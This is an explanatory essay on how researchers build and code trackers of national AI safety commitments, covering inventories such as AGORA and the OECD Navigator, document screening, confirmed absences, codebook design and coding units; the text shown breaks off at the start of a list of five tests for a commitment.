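# Measuring national AI safety commitments reliably across jurisdictions and languages

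## What is measured, and who measures it

Governments make AI safety commitments in statutes, decrees, strategies, guidelines and summit declarations. Research groups, professional associations and international organizations gather these texts into trackers, which are collections of AI policies that they keep up to date, usually with labels, counts or scores for each country. Officials, journalists and researchers use trackers to compare governments, typically to answer questions such as which countries require developers to test advanced AI models.

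*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest reading of national provisions on testing. It covers the laws and guidance of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, and counts each passage on testing that sets a duty, power, ban or promise and bears on general-purpose AI, the kind that can do many different tasks. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have such provisions, 136 in all. Six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those six apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI. The number of jurisdictions with testing provisions is therefore sixteen, or two if only binding provisions that apply to developers count. The paper's abstract implies one, because it states that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts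 a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Counting the EU's 27 members separately and adding South Korea gives 28. The figure of sixteen is also uncertain, because the text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions with nothing on evaluation, while the summary grid shows it as covered, which would make seventeen. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

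Other trackers report different results. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), from a Brazilian think tank, covers 734 AI policy instruments, which are individual documents such as statutes, guidelines and strategies. Twelve of them are laws, and the institute counts three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, in the EU, China and Peru. Schwab and colleagues reviewed Peru's texts eighteen months later and found no testing provision. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, lists a voluntary Australian safety standard with ten guardrails, including testing. Schwab and colleagues record 25 evaluation provisions for Australia, but 13 come from the state of New South Wales, whose assessment framework is mandatory only for the state's own agencies.

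Most of this disagreement comes from ambiguous words in the question. "Require" might refer to a statute enforced by fines or to a ministry's advice, and "developers" might include a hospital that adapts someone else's model. Anyone building a tracker has to define these terms before counting anything.

### What counts as a safety commitment

An AI safety commitment is a government's public undertaking to reduce serious harm from AI, whether or not it is legally binding. Both statutes and joint declarations can qualify. In September 2026, for example, twenty governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists among that month's main AI policy events. Company pledges do not qualify, although the Igarapé Institute's database includes both company principles and national laws.

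AI safety policy is hard to separate from AI ethics policy and industrial policy. AI ethics policy states the values that AI should respect, such as fairness, transparency and human dignity. Industrial policy promotes more and better AI through computing power, skills, investment and domestic companies. Many documents do all of this at once. The full title of South Korea's Framework Act includes both the development of AI and the establishment of trust. The Igarapé Institute describes Peru's law as chiefly promoting economic growth and national development, with less focus on safety, but includes it in its database for tracking safety and alignment instruments. If a national strategy spends forty pages on data centers and one on testing, any single label for the whole document will be misleading.

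The word "serious" also needs a threshold. Schwab and colleagues used the definition of a serious AI incident from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies), which includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious violations of human rights. Including human rights brings in much of what other people call ethics policy. Of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded, 21 concern fundamental rights, 11 concern loss of control (systems that people can no longer reliably correct or shut down), and 11 concern help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher who reserves "safety" for catastrophes would keep only the last two groups. The wider threshold seems better for comparing countries, provided that the tracker also records the type of harm, because users can filter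 out provisions they don't need but can't recover ones that were never included.

### Kinds of tracker

Trackers differ most in what one row of their data represents. In an inventory, a row is a policy, or sometimes a whole country. The largest well-known inventory is the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, which lists over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organizations. Its main audience is policy users and the national contact points who supply information on their governments' policies. Safety rules are only a small part of what it lists. Other entries include a chatbot for Canadian taxpayers and a tool that drafts tender documents. A count of entries per country therefore partly measures how much AI a government uses, and probably how diligently its officials report. Schwab and colleagues object that inventories of this kind often record which instruments a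 country holds and their status, but not which duties those instruments impose or on whom. The objection is fair, though the OECD does record whether an initiative is binding. That field describes the initiative as a whole, so it doesn't show when only one clause of a long document is binding.

The January 2026 edition of IAPP's inventory covers 29 jurisdictions, with several paragraphs on each. It omits Russia, which *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) lists among the six jurisdictions with the most AI laws introduced. IAPP warns that its map shows only which jurisdictions the inventory covers, not how active each government is, so a country's absence from the map doesn't mean it has no AI laws.

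An annotated archive holds the texts themselves, and a row can be as small as one section. One example is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. According to the observatory's *Documentation*, annotators usually work through each document segment by segment and decide which of 77 tags apply. The tags cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application. A second annotator then reviews the document and discusses any disagreements with the first. This makes the tags easier to test, since a skeptical reader can open the passage behind a tag and judge whether the tag fits. But the collection skews toward recent American law and policy, and the observatory gathers documents from other countries ad hoc, so a ranking of countries by tag count would mostly reflect where its staff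 have looked.

Digital Policy Alert is a log of policy events that the Swiss-based St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade has run since 2021. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story*, its team personally reviews each new regulation and links to the official source. Fritz and Giardini (2025), in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*, distinguish interventions (the policies themselves) from events (steps in a policy's life, such as a proposal or an adoption). The total changes substantially depending on which unit is counted. For example, one view of Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* shows 158 events that advance 96 policy changes. Digital Policy Alert covered over 50 jurisdictions in early 2025, and Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, put the figure at over 60 for October 2026.

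A log adds dates. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). A user who asked about testing in July would have found a legal duty that the office could not yet enforce.

In a scored index, each row is a country's score on one indicator, and the publisher combines the scores into a total. Two examples are the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition in 2024 covered 138 countries, and the Africa AI Governance Index 2026, published by the Kenyan organization Lawyers Hub. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that 97 policy fellows scored 80 indicators for each of 54 states and grouped them into eight weighted pillars. Every African sub-region did best on strategy and vision and worst on implementation and impact, a difference that a count of strategies would not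 have shown. The index also covers data centers and the supply of AI talent, so a state's total is not a measure of safety.

Subnational law also complicates any single national score. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reported that the United States ranked in the middle of an annual index of democratic and rights-based AI policy, and that state legislatures may be why it ranked that high.

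Promise-keeping scores start from a commitment and measure whether the government later kept it. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects commitments from G7 summit communiqués and scores each member's compliance on a scale from −1 to +1, so each row of data covers one commitment by one government.

Non-binding commitments are the hardest to find in these collections. The *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, an online survey of the trackers, lists voluntary commitments as a gap and calls non-binding AI governance poorly mapped. This gap is serious because most commitments are non-binding. Schwab and colleagues found only 22 percent of the provisions they studied in binding law.

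### Policy texts as data

Political scientists met these problems decades before AI policy tracking began. The Manifesto Project, which began in 1979, trains people, called coders, to split party election programs into single statements and assign each to one of 56 categories, such as support for expanding the welfare state. The share of statements in each category shows what a party emphasized, so researchers can compare a Swedish party in 1982 with a Spanish one in 2008. The Comparative Agendas Project grew out of work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones on American politics in the 1990s. Its national teams assign laws, hearings, speeches and budgets to one common list of topics, so researchers can compare attention to health or defense across countries. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, relies more on people than on texts. Several experts on each country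 rate features of its political system, and a statistical model adjusts for experts who grade more harshly than others.

The AI trackers resemble these projects. AGORA's tags work much like the Agendas topics, except that one segment can have many tags. The Africa index is closer to V-Dem, with researchers scoring their home countries. But it has only 97 fellows for 54 states, fewer than two per state, while V-Dem aims for at least five experts on each question. The older projects also have a long published argument about how often their coders agree and what the resulting numbers mean, which a tracker from 2024 can't have yet.

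### Two coders, one mistake

Coders work from a codebook, a set of written rules that define each category and when coders must apply it. A coder may be a person or a language model. Suppose a codebook has a category called "requires testing", which coders must apply to any text that uses mandatory language about testing AI models. Two coders, working separately, read Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, the guideline's check sheets require testing, with a verification step before release and another after a major model update. Both coders apply the category, so Japan is listed as a country that requires developers to test.

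The two coders agree perfectly, but both are wrong. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, so a developer without government customers has no obligations under it. The codebook has no instruction to check whom a duty applies to, so additional coders using it would make the same mistake.

Reliability is perfect in this example because independent coders give the same text the same code, but validity is poor because the codes do not capture well what the researcher set out to measure. Researchers can calculate reliability from the codes alone, whereas judging validity takes an argument about the concept and often some outside knowledge, and the argument does not always settle the question. For example, a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that the recipients of ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". A coder who looked only at legal form would enter a zero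 for Japan, which is legally correct but may understate the pressure on companies.

### From document to ranking

A country's place in a ranking comes at the end of a chain of decisions, and most of them can move it:

1. Researchers decide which documents are in scope and search for them. Schwab and colleagues ended up with 101 instruments.
2. They choose the unit of coding, the piece of text that receives a code: a whole document, a section or a single statement. Schwab and colleagues made one record per section, and they caution that their counts show where the content is dense, which is different from where obligations are strong.
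3. Coders apply the codebook. A careful team also separates a blank from a confirmed absence, a recorded finding that a completed search turned up nothing. South Africa is a confirmed absence in the middle-power study, after a search and an expert check, and its one candidate document was a draft policy that the government withdrew in April 2026.
4. Someone tests the coding, either by having a second coder repeat it or by asking experts on the country.
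5. The team reduces many codes to one value per country. Schwab and colleagues let the most legally forceful instrument decide, so one provision and twenty provisions can produce the same cell in their grid. A team that added the provisions up would get a different order of countries from the same codes.
6. For an index, the publisher weights the values, combines them into a score and sorts the countries.

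By the sixth step, a reader can no longer tell whether Japan's position rests on a statute or a purchasing check sheet unless the publisher has released the underlying codes.

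## Choosing the documents

Nobody has a complete list of what governments have promised about AI. The promises appear in official gazettes, budget laws, ministry websites and purchasing manuals, and some exist only as remarks to reporters. Before counting anything, a research team has to select a fixed set of texts. It chooses where to look and what words to search for, applies a test for which texts to include, notes each text's legal status, and decides how to treat updates and duplicates. Mistakes at this stage are harder to catch than coding mistakes, because a second coder may notice a mislabeled law, but no coder sees a law that the search missed.

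### Where the entries come from

Most teams start from an existing policy tracker. Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's AI Policy Navigator and UNESCO's country profiles for orientation, then searched gazettes, statute databases and the websites of the responsible ministries and regulators. They accepted no summaries or news reports as sources. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, list other trackers among AGORA's sources, including the OECD's and IAPP's, alongside official American databases. The consultancy Oxera (2026) built a map of European AI policy mainly from the Navigator. Two trackers that agree about a country may therefore have relied on the same original entry. Oxera also had to add some policies missing from the Navigator by hand, even though its map covers only the European Economic Area and the UK, where official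 reporting ought to be at its best.

Other lists borrow heavily from the OECD's, so it matters how policies get onto it. According to the OECD's guidance for national contact points, each country can appoint these officials to add AI policies through an online survey and correct the country's earlier answers. OECD analysts also add and edit entries. For example, a contact point added the Navigator's entry for itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), and an OECD analyst later updated it. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the documentation for a tool that draws on the inventory, submissions appear on the site immediately and contact points validate the data twice a year. The OECD doesn't vet submissions for effectiveness, so an entry shows only that somebody reported a policy.

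The same documentation reports 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents in the inventory, up from just over 1,300 initiatives at launch. Some of that growth came from an effort to collect missing policies before the Toolkit's release, so that each policy option would have examples from several regions. A chart of the inventory's size over time would make this effort look like a surge in policymaking.

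Search terms can also favor some countries. Schwab and colleagues used the same terms everywhere, translated into the language of the source: the various names for general-purpose AI, plus words such as audit, testing, prohibition and serious incident. They searched for every term whether or not they expected to find anything, which guards against searching hardest in countries already known for regulating.

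### What counts as an AI document

AGORA includes laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Arnold and colleagues accept that this wording requires judgment, so they give screeners rules of thumb. A text doesn't address AI substantively if it mentions AI only in passing or only in language without legal effect, such as the congressional findings in many American bills. A text need not use the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a rule on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify. The word "directly" generally excludes laws older than modern machine learning, even those broad enough to cover AI. For example, AGORA excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes a federal regulation that applies the Act to discriminatory AI.

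The OECD's test is much looser than AGORA's. Its guidance allows any initiative that mentions AI or a related field, so a data protection law with one reference to automated decision-making can enter the Navigator. AGORA's screeners would probably reject the same law if the reference had no operative effect. Neither rule is wrong, but counts from the two inventories aren't comparable.

One person screens each document for AGORA and can consult the wider team on hard cases. Two people then review the tags on every included document. The second reviewer can question a wrongly included document but has no reason to look at one that the screener rejected, so wrongful rejections are much less likely to be found. Arnold and colleagues hoped to move to double screening when they had the staff. Schwab and colleagues tried to reduce screening errors with an eight-step decision chart, which all five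 of their researchers followed, and they published a sample of twelve rejected texts so that outsiders can see where the boundary fell.

The older general laws that AGORA omits matter a good deal for safety. Arnold and colleagues give securities regulation, civil rights law and the common law of torts (the rules on compensation for harm) as examples. The same reasoning excludes product safety law that predates modern AI, though they don't mention it. Suppose one country passes a new regulation on AI in children's toys, while its neighbor has a decades-old statute that makes sellers liable for any unsafe toy, with or without AI. AGORA would include only the new regulation, although parents in the neighboring country may be better protected.

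Arnold and colleagues defend the exclusion on practical grounds. The set of general laws that might bear on AI is potentially unbounded, and lawyers could argue over whether any given statute applies. These are good reasons, and AGORA reduces the effect of the exclusion by admitting guidance that applies an old law to AI, but only for governments that write such guidance. A regulator that enforces an old statute against an AI product without issuing guidance leaves no document for AGORA to include. AGORA's tags are therefore best read as a measure of new, AI-specific rule-making. A tracker meant to compare protection would need a second, short list for each country, covering a few fixed areas of general law such as product safety and liability.

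The order of the screening tests can change which provisions are included. Schwab and colleagues studied general-purpose AI, but many of the texts they read refer to AI in general. They decided to keep any provision on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, however general its wording, and to check for these before asking whether a text was specific to general-purpose AI. In the opposite order, the specificity test tended to exclude the provisions that a safety researcher would most want.

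### From 205 countries to 74 documents

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for a national AI strategy in each of 205 UN member and non-member countries, including Niue and Transnistria. To count, a document had to be strictly about AI and cover the whole country. The title didn't matter, so action plans and policy frameworks could qualify. The definition excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service.

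| Stage | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | countries and territories | 205 |
| Strategy published | countries | 95 |
| Strategy in preparation | countries | 30 |
| Strategy called for | countries | 5 |
| Coded | documents | 74 |

The unit changes in the last row, which counts documents. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that they couldn't access or that weren't in English, which is a separate source of bias. They also counted each updated strategy as an additional document, so a country such as Canada can appear more than once, and the 74 strategies they coded do not represent 74 of 95 countries. They report that 71 of the 74 strategies support national AI research, but this is a share of documents, and a government that revises its strategy often has more weight in it than a government that wrote only one.

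The paper is inconsistent about how many countries the 74 documents represent. Its appendix names 93 countries with a strategy rather than 95. It marks ten of these as inaccessible and another 20 as non-English, which leaves 63 countries, so eleven of the 74 documents would have to be updates. But the paper gives the number of excluded non-English strategies as eleven, and 95 minus ten minus eleven is already 74, so none of the documents could be updates. The appendix also lists 32 countries with a strategy in preparation, two more than the text, so perhaps two countries moved from one group to the other while the paper was in progress. These discrepancies probably don't affect the main findings, but saying that the study covers 74 countries could overstate the number by eleven.

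The definition also affected the count for national security. Faveri and Bhasin found it among the goals of only 15 strategies, and they suggest that countries may address it in separate security strategies. Their rule excluded the AI strategy of Canada's defense department. Because they chose general documents, the low count is weak evidence that governments care little about national security.

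### Status, updates and duplicates

A dataset of texts needs to record whether each one is proposed, adopted or defunct. For South Africa, Schwab and colleagues found only a withdrawn draft, while Faveri and Bhasin list the country among those with a published strategy. The two teams may have had different documents in mind, but a published draft could also meet both of Faveri and Bhasin's conditions, since neither concerns formal adoption.

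AGORA gives each document one of three statuses: proposed, enacted or defunct. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines "enacted" to include texts that have final approval but haven't yet taken effect, so a statute in a two-year transition period has the same status as one that inspectors already apply. The "defunct" status gives even less information about whether a rule applied. AGORA's record *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers a memorandum that required US federal agencies to manage the risks of their AI systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which issued the memorandum, has since rescinded and replaced it, and AGORA now describes it as "proposed and/or enacted" but defunct. The dataset has columns for the dates of proposal and latest activity but not for the date of enactment, so a user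 can't tell from the table alone how long a defunct rule applied, or whether it ever did.

Updates are easier to handle if each version has a start and end date, since users can then look up what was in force on any given day. Schwab and colleagues use a simpler method, admitting only texts adopted or published by 30 July 2026 and depositing numbered snapshots of the dataset as they revise it. Their figures are therefore reproducible but go out of date. AGORA adds records as soon as someone has screened them and completes them later, so two people who download it a month apart may get different tags for the same law.

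Duplicates arise when one document has two names or when one law is split into several records. AGORA lists a June 2026 US executive order as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, while the official title spells out "Artificial Intelligence". AGORA stores both names on one record, but a researcher who merged two trackers by matching titles would probably count the order twice. The annual US defense authorization act is one very large law with AI sections scattered through it, and AGORA's staff split such packages into separate records. In July 2024 the archive held 168 fully annotated instruments, of which 140 were US federal laws or regulations or sections of them, so the total is larger than the number of laws and policies behind it. Splitting makes sense for tagging, as long as the tracker keeps a field that links each section to its parent law.

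### Blank cells and confirmed absences

Suppose a tracker has a column for "duty to report serious AI incidents" and Kenya's cell is empty. Kenya may have no such duty, or nobody may have looked. Someone may have looked only at the digital ministry and missed the banking regulator, or the relevant text may have been in a language the researcher couldn't read. Readers will usually take the blank to mean that Kenya has no such duty.

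Official questionnaires can build in the same ambiguity. The OECD's guidance tells contact points to leave a question blank if they can't answer it or it doesn't apply, and to contact the OECD about it. The AI Policy Toolkit, which governments use to assess their own policies, offers "No/Don't know" as a single answer. That may suit a planning exercise, because a ministry that doesn't know whether it has an oversight body needs to find out, but the answer is nearly useless as data on what governments have committed to.

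Schwab and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring researchers to complete a search before recording that a provision is absent. For each jurisdiction, one researcher had to examine every class of source and then show the findings to an outside expert. The search was complete if the expert could name no further instrument. The researcher could then enter a confirmed absence for a topic, such as incident reporting, only if none of the collected texts contained a provision on it. Researchers who couldn't finish the search or weren't satisfied with it entered "coverage uncertain", which called for more investigation or a check by two researchers.

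A confirmed absence doesn't prove that no such provision exists anywhere in the country's law. The finding also depends heavily on the expert, who may know a country's AI bills well but never have read its rules on medical devices. Even so, a documented search lets critics identify sources the researcher skipped or search terms that were missing, which they can't do with an undocumented blank.

Using this method, five researchers spent a little over seven weeks finding and coding texts for 20 jurisdictions and four topics. At that rate, the same team would need about a year and a half to cover Faveri and Bhasin's 205 jurisdictions, and would then need to repeat the work. People who run large trackers therefore have a reason to leave cells blank. With less work, they can record the date of the last search and the sources it covered, so that users can at least tell whether a country was checked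 recently or never checked.

A zero needs to be read as cautiously as a blank. Faveri and Bhasin gave each strategy a 1 for every code they found in it and a 0 for every code they didn't. A 0 for human rights goals applies only to that document, and the same government may have written strong protections into its data protection law, which their definition of a strategy excluded.

### A change of vocabulary

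On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their reports, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory texts (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Agencies needn't rewrite existing documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order keeps the legal definition of AI and attaches the new name to it. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term and possible changes to existing statutes, so the wording of US law may change too.

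This is a serious problem for anyone who finds documents by keyword. A federal memorandum that uses only the new term won't turn up in a search for "artificial intelligence", even if it imposes a new testing duty on every agency. A researcher who kept the old search terms would see an apparent fall in American policy activity from October 2026 and might wrongly report it as a retreat.

The change in terms is also uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that describes an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". A tracker that covers both federal and state governments now needs to search for both sets of terms, because a search for the old terms alone will miss an unpredictable share of federal texts.

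Adding the new terms to the search also introduces errors. Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and searching for it was a good way to find policies on extreme risk. The same search will now also return routine federal paperwork. "SI" is a worse search term because it is the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units and appears throughout technical documents.

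AGORA's screening rule should handle the change well, because its screeners judge what a text regulates and don't require any particular term. But AGORA's staff find some candidates through saved database queries, and a text that those queries miss may never reach a screener. A sensible safeguard is to keep a set of documents known to be relevant, including some from after the order, and check regularly that the search still finds them. Searching for citations of the US Code section that defines AI would help find formal documents, though few press releases will cite it.

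### Commitments without a public text

Some commitments have no official text to search. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which the US government funds, reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) and noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The headline uses "SI", so a headline search for "AI" would miss the report as well. *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by Catherine Thorbecke, gives China's broader and vaguer account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

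If the agreement holds, it could matter more than most of the guidelines that trackers store. AGORA would leave it out because it accepts only written instruments, a limit that Arnold and colleagues warn gives an incomplete picture of governance. But adding the agreement to both countries' records without qualification would be careless. Bessent can speak for the United States, but his remark is only second-hand evidence of what China undertook, and the Chinese wording doesn't mention military decisions. A tracker could enter it as an oral commitment, with the speaker and the date, and mark the Chinese side as reported by the other party. A later written text would replace the entry, and the continued lack of one would become informative.

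Defense policy is harder to cover because governments often keep their written rules secret. Schwab and colleagues left out defense and national security, reasoning that any count would be systematically incomplete because researchers can't tell an unpublished instrument from one that doesn't exist. Their results therefore describe civilian rules only. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found comparable exemptions across their sample. Leaving out the whole field loses some public documents, such as the Canadian defense department's AI strategy, but including only public documents would tend to favor more open governments and make differences in openness look like differences in policy.

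Secrecy can also affect part of a public document. The American order of June 2026 is published, but it sets up classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's summary, which a language model wrote and no editor had yet reviewed. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology news site heise online, adds that the National Security Agency will use the secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models under a voluntary framework. A coder can record that the United States has set up government testing of advanced models, but not how capable a model must be before the framework covers it. Anyone comparing the framework with the published computing threshold in the EU's AI Act would need that detail. A blank cell would suggest that the order sets no threshold, so the entry should state that a threshold exists and that the government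 hasn't published it.

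## Writing the codebook

Once researchers have chosen their documents, they can write the codebook. Everyday words cause most of the difficulty. "Testing" can mean a laboratory probing a model for dangerous abilities, a hospital checking that a diagnostic tool works, or a ministry measuring how fast its staff adopt new software. Researchers have to specify in the codebook which of these count as testing.

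### What an entry contains

Each category has its own entry in the codebook. For AGORA's "Evaluation" category, Arnold and colleagues give a definition, a sample passage and some keywords. The definition covers requiring or encouraging the systematic evaluation of AI systems, or of larger systems that contain AI, and the keywords include "audit", "metric" and "red team" (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The sample passage directs the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics for bringing AI into military platforms and operations. It fits the definition, but it concerns how well the department adopts AI and has little to do with danger. Anyone who treats the "Evaluation" tag as a sign of safety testing will therefore count some documents that don't deal with safety.

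A fuller entry adds rules for what to include and exclude. Schwab and colleagues accept a provision on evaluation only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something and specifies what. A duty to commission an annual audit doesn't qualify if the text doesn't specify what the audit examines. That exclusion is probably more useful to coders than the definition, because it settles a case they would otherwise argue about.

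An entry for a duty to test models before release might look like this:

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A provision that obliges the company that built a general-purpose model to test it for serious harm before release |
| Include | Duties to let an outside body run the tests |
| Exclude | Recommendations; tests of commercial performance; duties that apply only to government suppliers |
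| Clear example | A developer may not release a model until it has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons |
| Borderline, counts | A developer must "assess risks" before release, and an annex defines assessment to include testing |
| Borderline, doesn't count | A developer must publish a summary of any tests it chose to run |

The exclusion for government suppliers would have stopped the two coders who agreed, wrongly, that Japan's purchasing guideline requires developers to test.

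Borderline examples deserve the most space, and the distinctions can be very fine. The University of Toronto's G7 researchers code summit communiqués using the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Under its rules, a statement that leaders support an institution's "efforts" or "reforms" is a commitment, but a statement that they support its "principles" or "role" is not. This is presumably because efforts need money and staff while principles don't. Coders can disagree with this reasoning as long as they all apply the rule the same way.

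Codebooks also need a rule about what counts as evidence. Schwab and colleagues record a type of risk only where a specific passage mentions it, and never infer it from the sector a document regulates. Without that rule, a coder reading a banking regulation might tick "systemic financial risk" out of habit.

Finally, the categories have to separate the texts from one another. Schwab and colleagues sort bans by whether they target what a system can do, what people use it for, or a harmful result. They rejected a simpler division into behaviors and uses because it would have put nearly every ban in one category, since legislatures mostly regulate the conduct of people and companies. With the finer scheme, they found that bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by almost four to one. An authority can check compliance with a capability ban before a system is released, but it can usually enforce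 a ban on a use only after somebody breaks it.

### Piloting and revising

Codebook entries are rarely right at the first attempt, so teams usually run a pilot. Two or more coders separately label a small, varied batch of texts, then go through every disagreement. A coder who misread an entry needs training, but if both readings fit the entry, it needs another rule or example. The coders then try a fresh batch, because having discussed the old one, they would agree on it even if the entries were still unclear. When the entries stop changing, the team freezes the codebook and relabels the pilot texts.

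AGORA's team revised its codes in response to comments from annotators and users, and its leaders developed the codes for governance strategies over the first several months of annotation. This let the codes fit real documents, but a document labeled in the first month won't have a code added in the fourth unless someone goes back to it. Otherwise, the strategy it describes will seem to have spread among governments over time. AGORA also keeps a searchable store of past questions and answers so that annotators can use earlier decisions to guide later ones. Even so, agreement between separate pairs of coders varied considerably from one code to another.

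Decades of additions have left the G7 manual inconsistent in places. The researchers have assessed summits since 1996, and the 2026 version mixes notes dated 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2026 with much older text. It lists "urge" among the verbs that don't create a commitment, yet one of its examples of a commitment is a 2014 G7 statement on Ukraine whose operative verb is "urge". Its dictionary also leaves the entries for "governance" and "reform" blank. Experienced coders can probably work around these problems from memory, but the project depends partly on volunteers, and new ones have only the manual to rely on.

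A codebook can also need revision when an outside standard it relies on changes. In May, Global Trade Alert (2024) published a comparison of AI rulebooks, part of Digital Policy Alert's work on AI, that matched legal requirements to the OECD's AI principles. It had to update the comparison in June because the OECD had changed the principles.

A team that doubts one of its rules can rerun the analysis without it. Schwab and colleagues included documents that define only generative AI, a narrower class than general-purpose AI, and worried that this might explain why so many of the provisions they found concern outputs and uses. They removed the twelve documents that qualified only on that ground, which contained 12 percent of the provisions. The pattern became slightly stronger, so the rule had not produced it.

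### Units of coding

The Manifesto Project divides party programs into quasi-sentences, each a single statement no longer than a sentence. "We will hire more nurses and lower the retirement age" is one sentence but two quasi-sentences, one on health and one on pensions. The project reports each topic's share of a program's quasi-sentences, so a long program doesn't outweigh a short one. The drawback is that coders must decide where to split sentences, and two coders can disagree about how many statements there are before they consider what the statements mean.

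This method works less well for statutes than for party programs. A single legal duty may depend on a definition in Article 3, an exemption in Article 7 and a list of tests in an annex. Cutting the law into statements separates the duty from the words that limit it.

AGORA began by coding whole documents. In July 2024 a typical document had eight codes, and one had 43. With that many codes on one law, "Evaluation" might refer to a long chapter or half a sentence. Annotators now code most documents by segment, and according to the Emerging Technology Observatory they judge each segment on its own, without following cross-references or looking up defined terms. A section that only orders companies to comply with an annex on testing would probably not be coded "Evaluation", but the annex would. Combining the segments gives the right codes for the whole law, but someone searching for the section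 that imposes the duty may miss it.

Schwab and colleagues work between these extremes, with one record for each section of a law. Suppose a section requires developers to test a model before release and again after each major update. The Manifesto Project's method would probably find two statements. AGORA's original method would add one tag to the whole law. Schwab and colleagues would make two records, because they split a section when its tests fall at different points in a model's life. Three defensible methods therefore give counts of two, one and two, and the gap widens with every further section that requires tests, because AGORA's count stays at one.

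The totals in Digital Policy Alert's report of November 2026 differ much more. It counts 1,756 policy and enforcement developments but only 84 AI laws and regulations, from 19 jurisdictions. Those 84 texts contain 454 provisions, which contain 935 requirements. All four totals can be correct because they count different things. The largest is the easiest to misuse, because it includes enforcement cases and each step in a law's history. A journalist who described the 1,756 developments as AI laws would give a figure about twenty times too high.

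Comparing totals over time is just as risky. In 2024, Global Trade Alert found 744 requirements in eleven rulebooks, an average of 68 each. In 2026 it found 935, an average of eleven per rulebook. The later set may include many short laws, or the analysts may have changed what they count as a single requirement. The two totals therefore don't establish that AI requirements grew by a quarter in two and a half years.

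The best coding unit depends on the question. Someone asking whether a country requires testing needs provisions. Statements work better for measuring how much of a strategy concerns safety, and documents for counting the laws a company's lawyers must read. Small units are safer for a general tracker because users can combine them later, but can't split a label on a whole document without rereading it.

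### AGORA's 77 codes

AGORA's codes fall into five groups:

| Group | What the codes record | Where the codes came from | Sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors governed | Features of an AI system that make harm more likely | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency | Bias |
| Harms addressed | Damage that the document aims to prevent | Categories that Georgetown researchers developed for a database of AI incidents | Harm to physical health or safety |
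| Governance strategies | What the document does about AI | AGORA's leaders, during early annotation | Evaluation |
| Incentives for compliance | Rewards and penalties | Incentives common in AI statutes and regulations | Access to business opportunities |
| Application domains addressed | Sectors that the document covers | An industry classification from studies of AI investment | Transportation |

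Governance strategies are the largest group. Risk factors and harms are easy to confuse, so AGORA treats harms as the consequences of risks. A system's poor security is a risk factor, and the money its users lose when someone breaks in is a harm. A rule requiring manufacturers to run clinical tests on a diagnostic device could receive both "Harm to physical health or safety" and "Evaluation".

The codes identify what a text is about, but they show much less about who has to act and how firmly. "Evaluation", for example, covers texts that encourage evaluation as well as texts that require it. Some of this information is in separate columns, but their labels can be misleading. The documentation defines the column "Primarily applies to the public sector", contrary to its name, as true when a document applies mainly to the private sector or civil society.

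### Five tests for a commitment

The Global Governance Program's manual has a narrower purpose, which is to decide whether a sentence in a summit document is a promise at all. A sentence must pass five tests:

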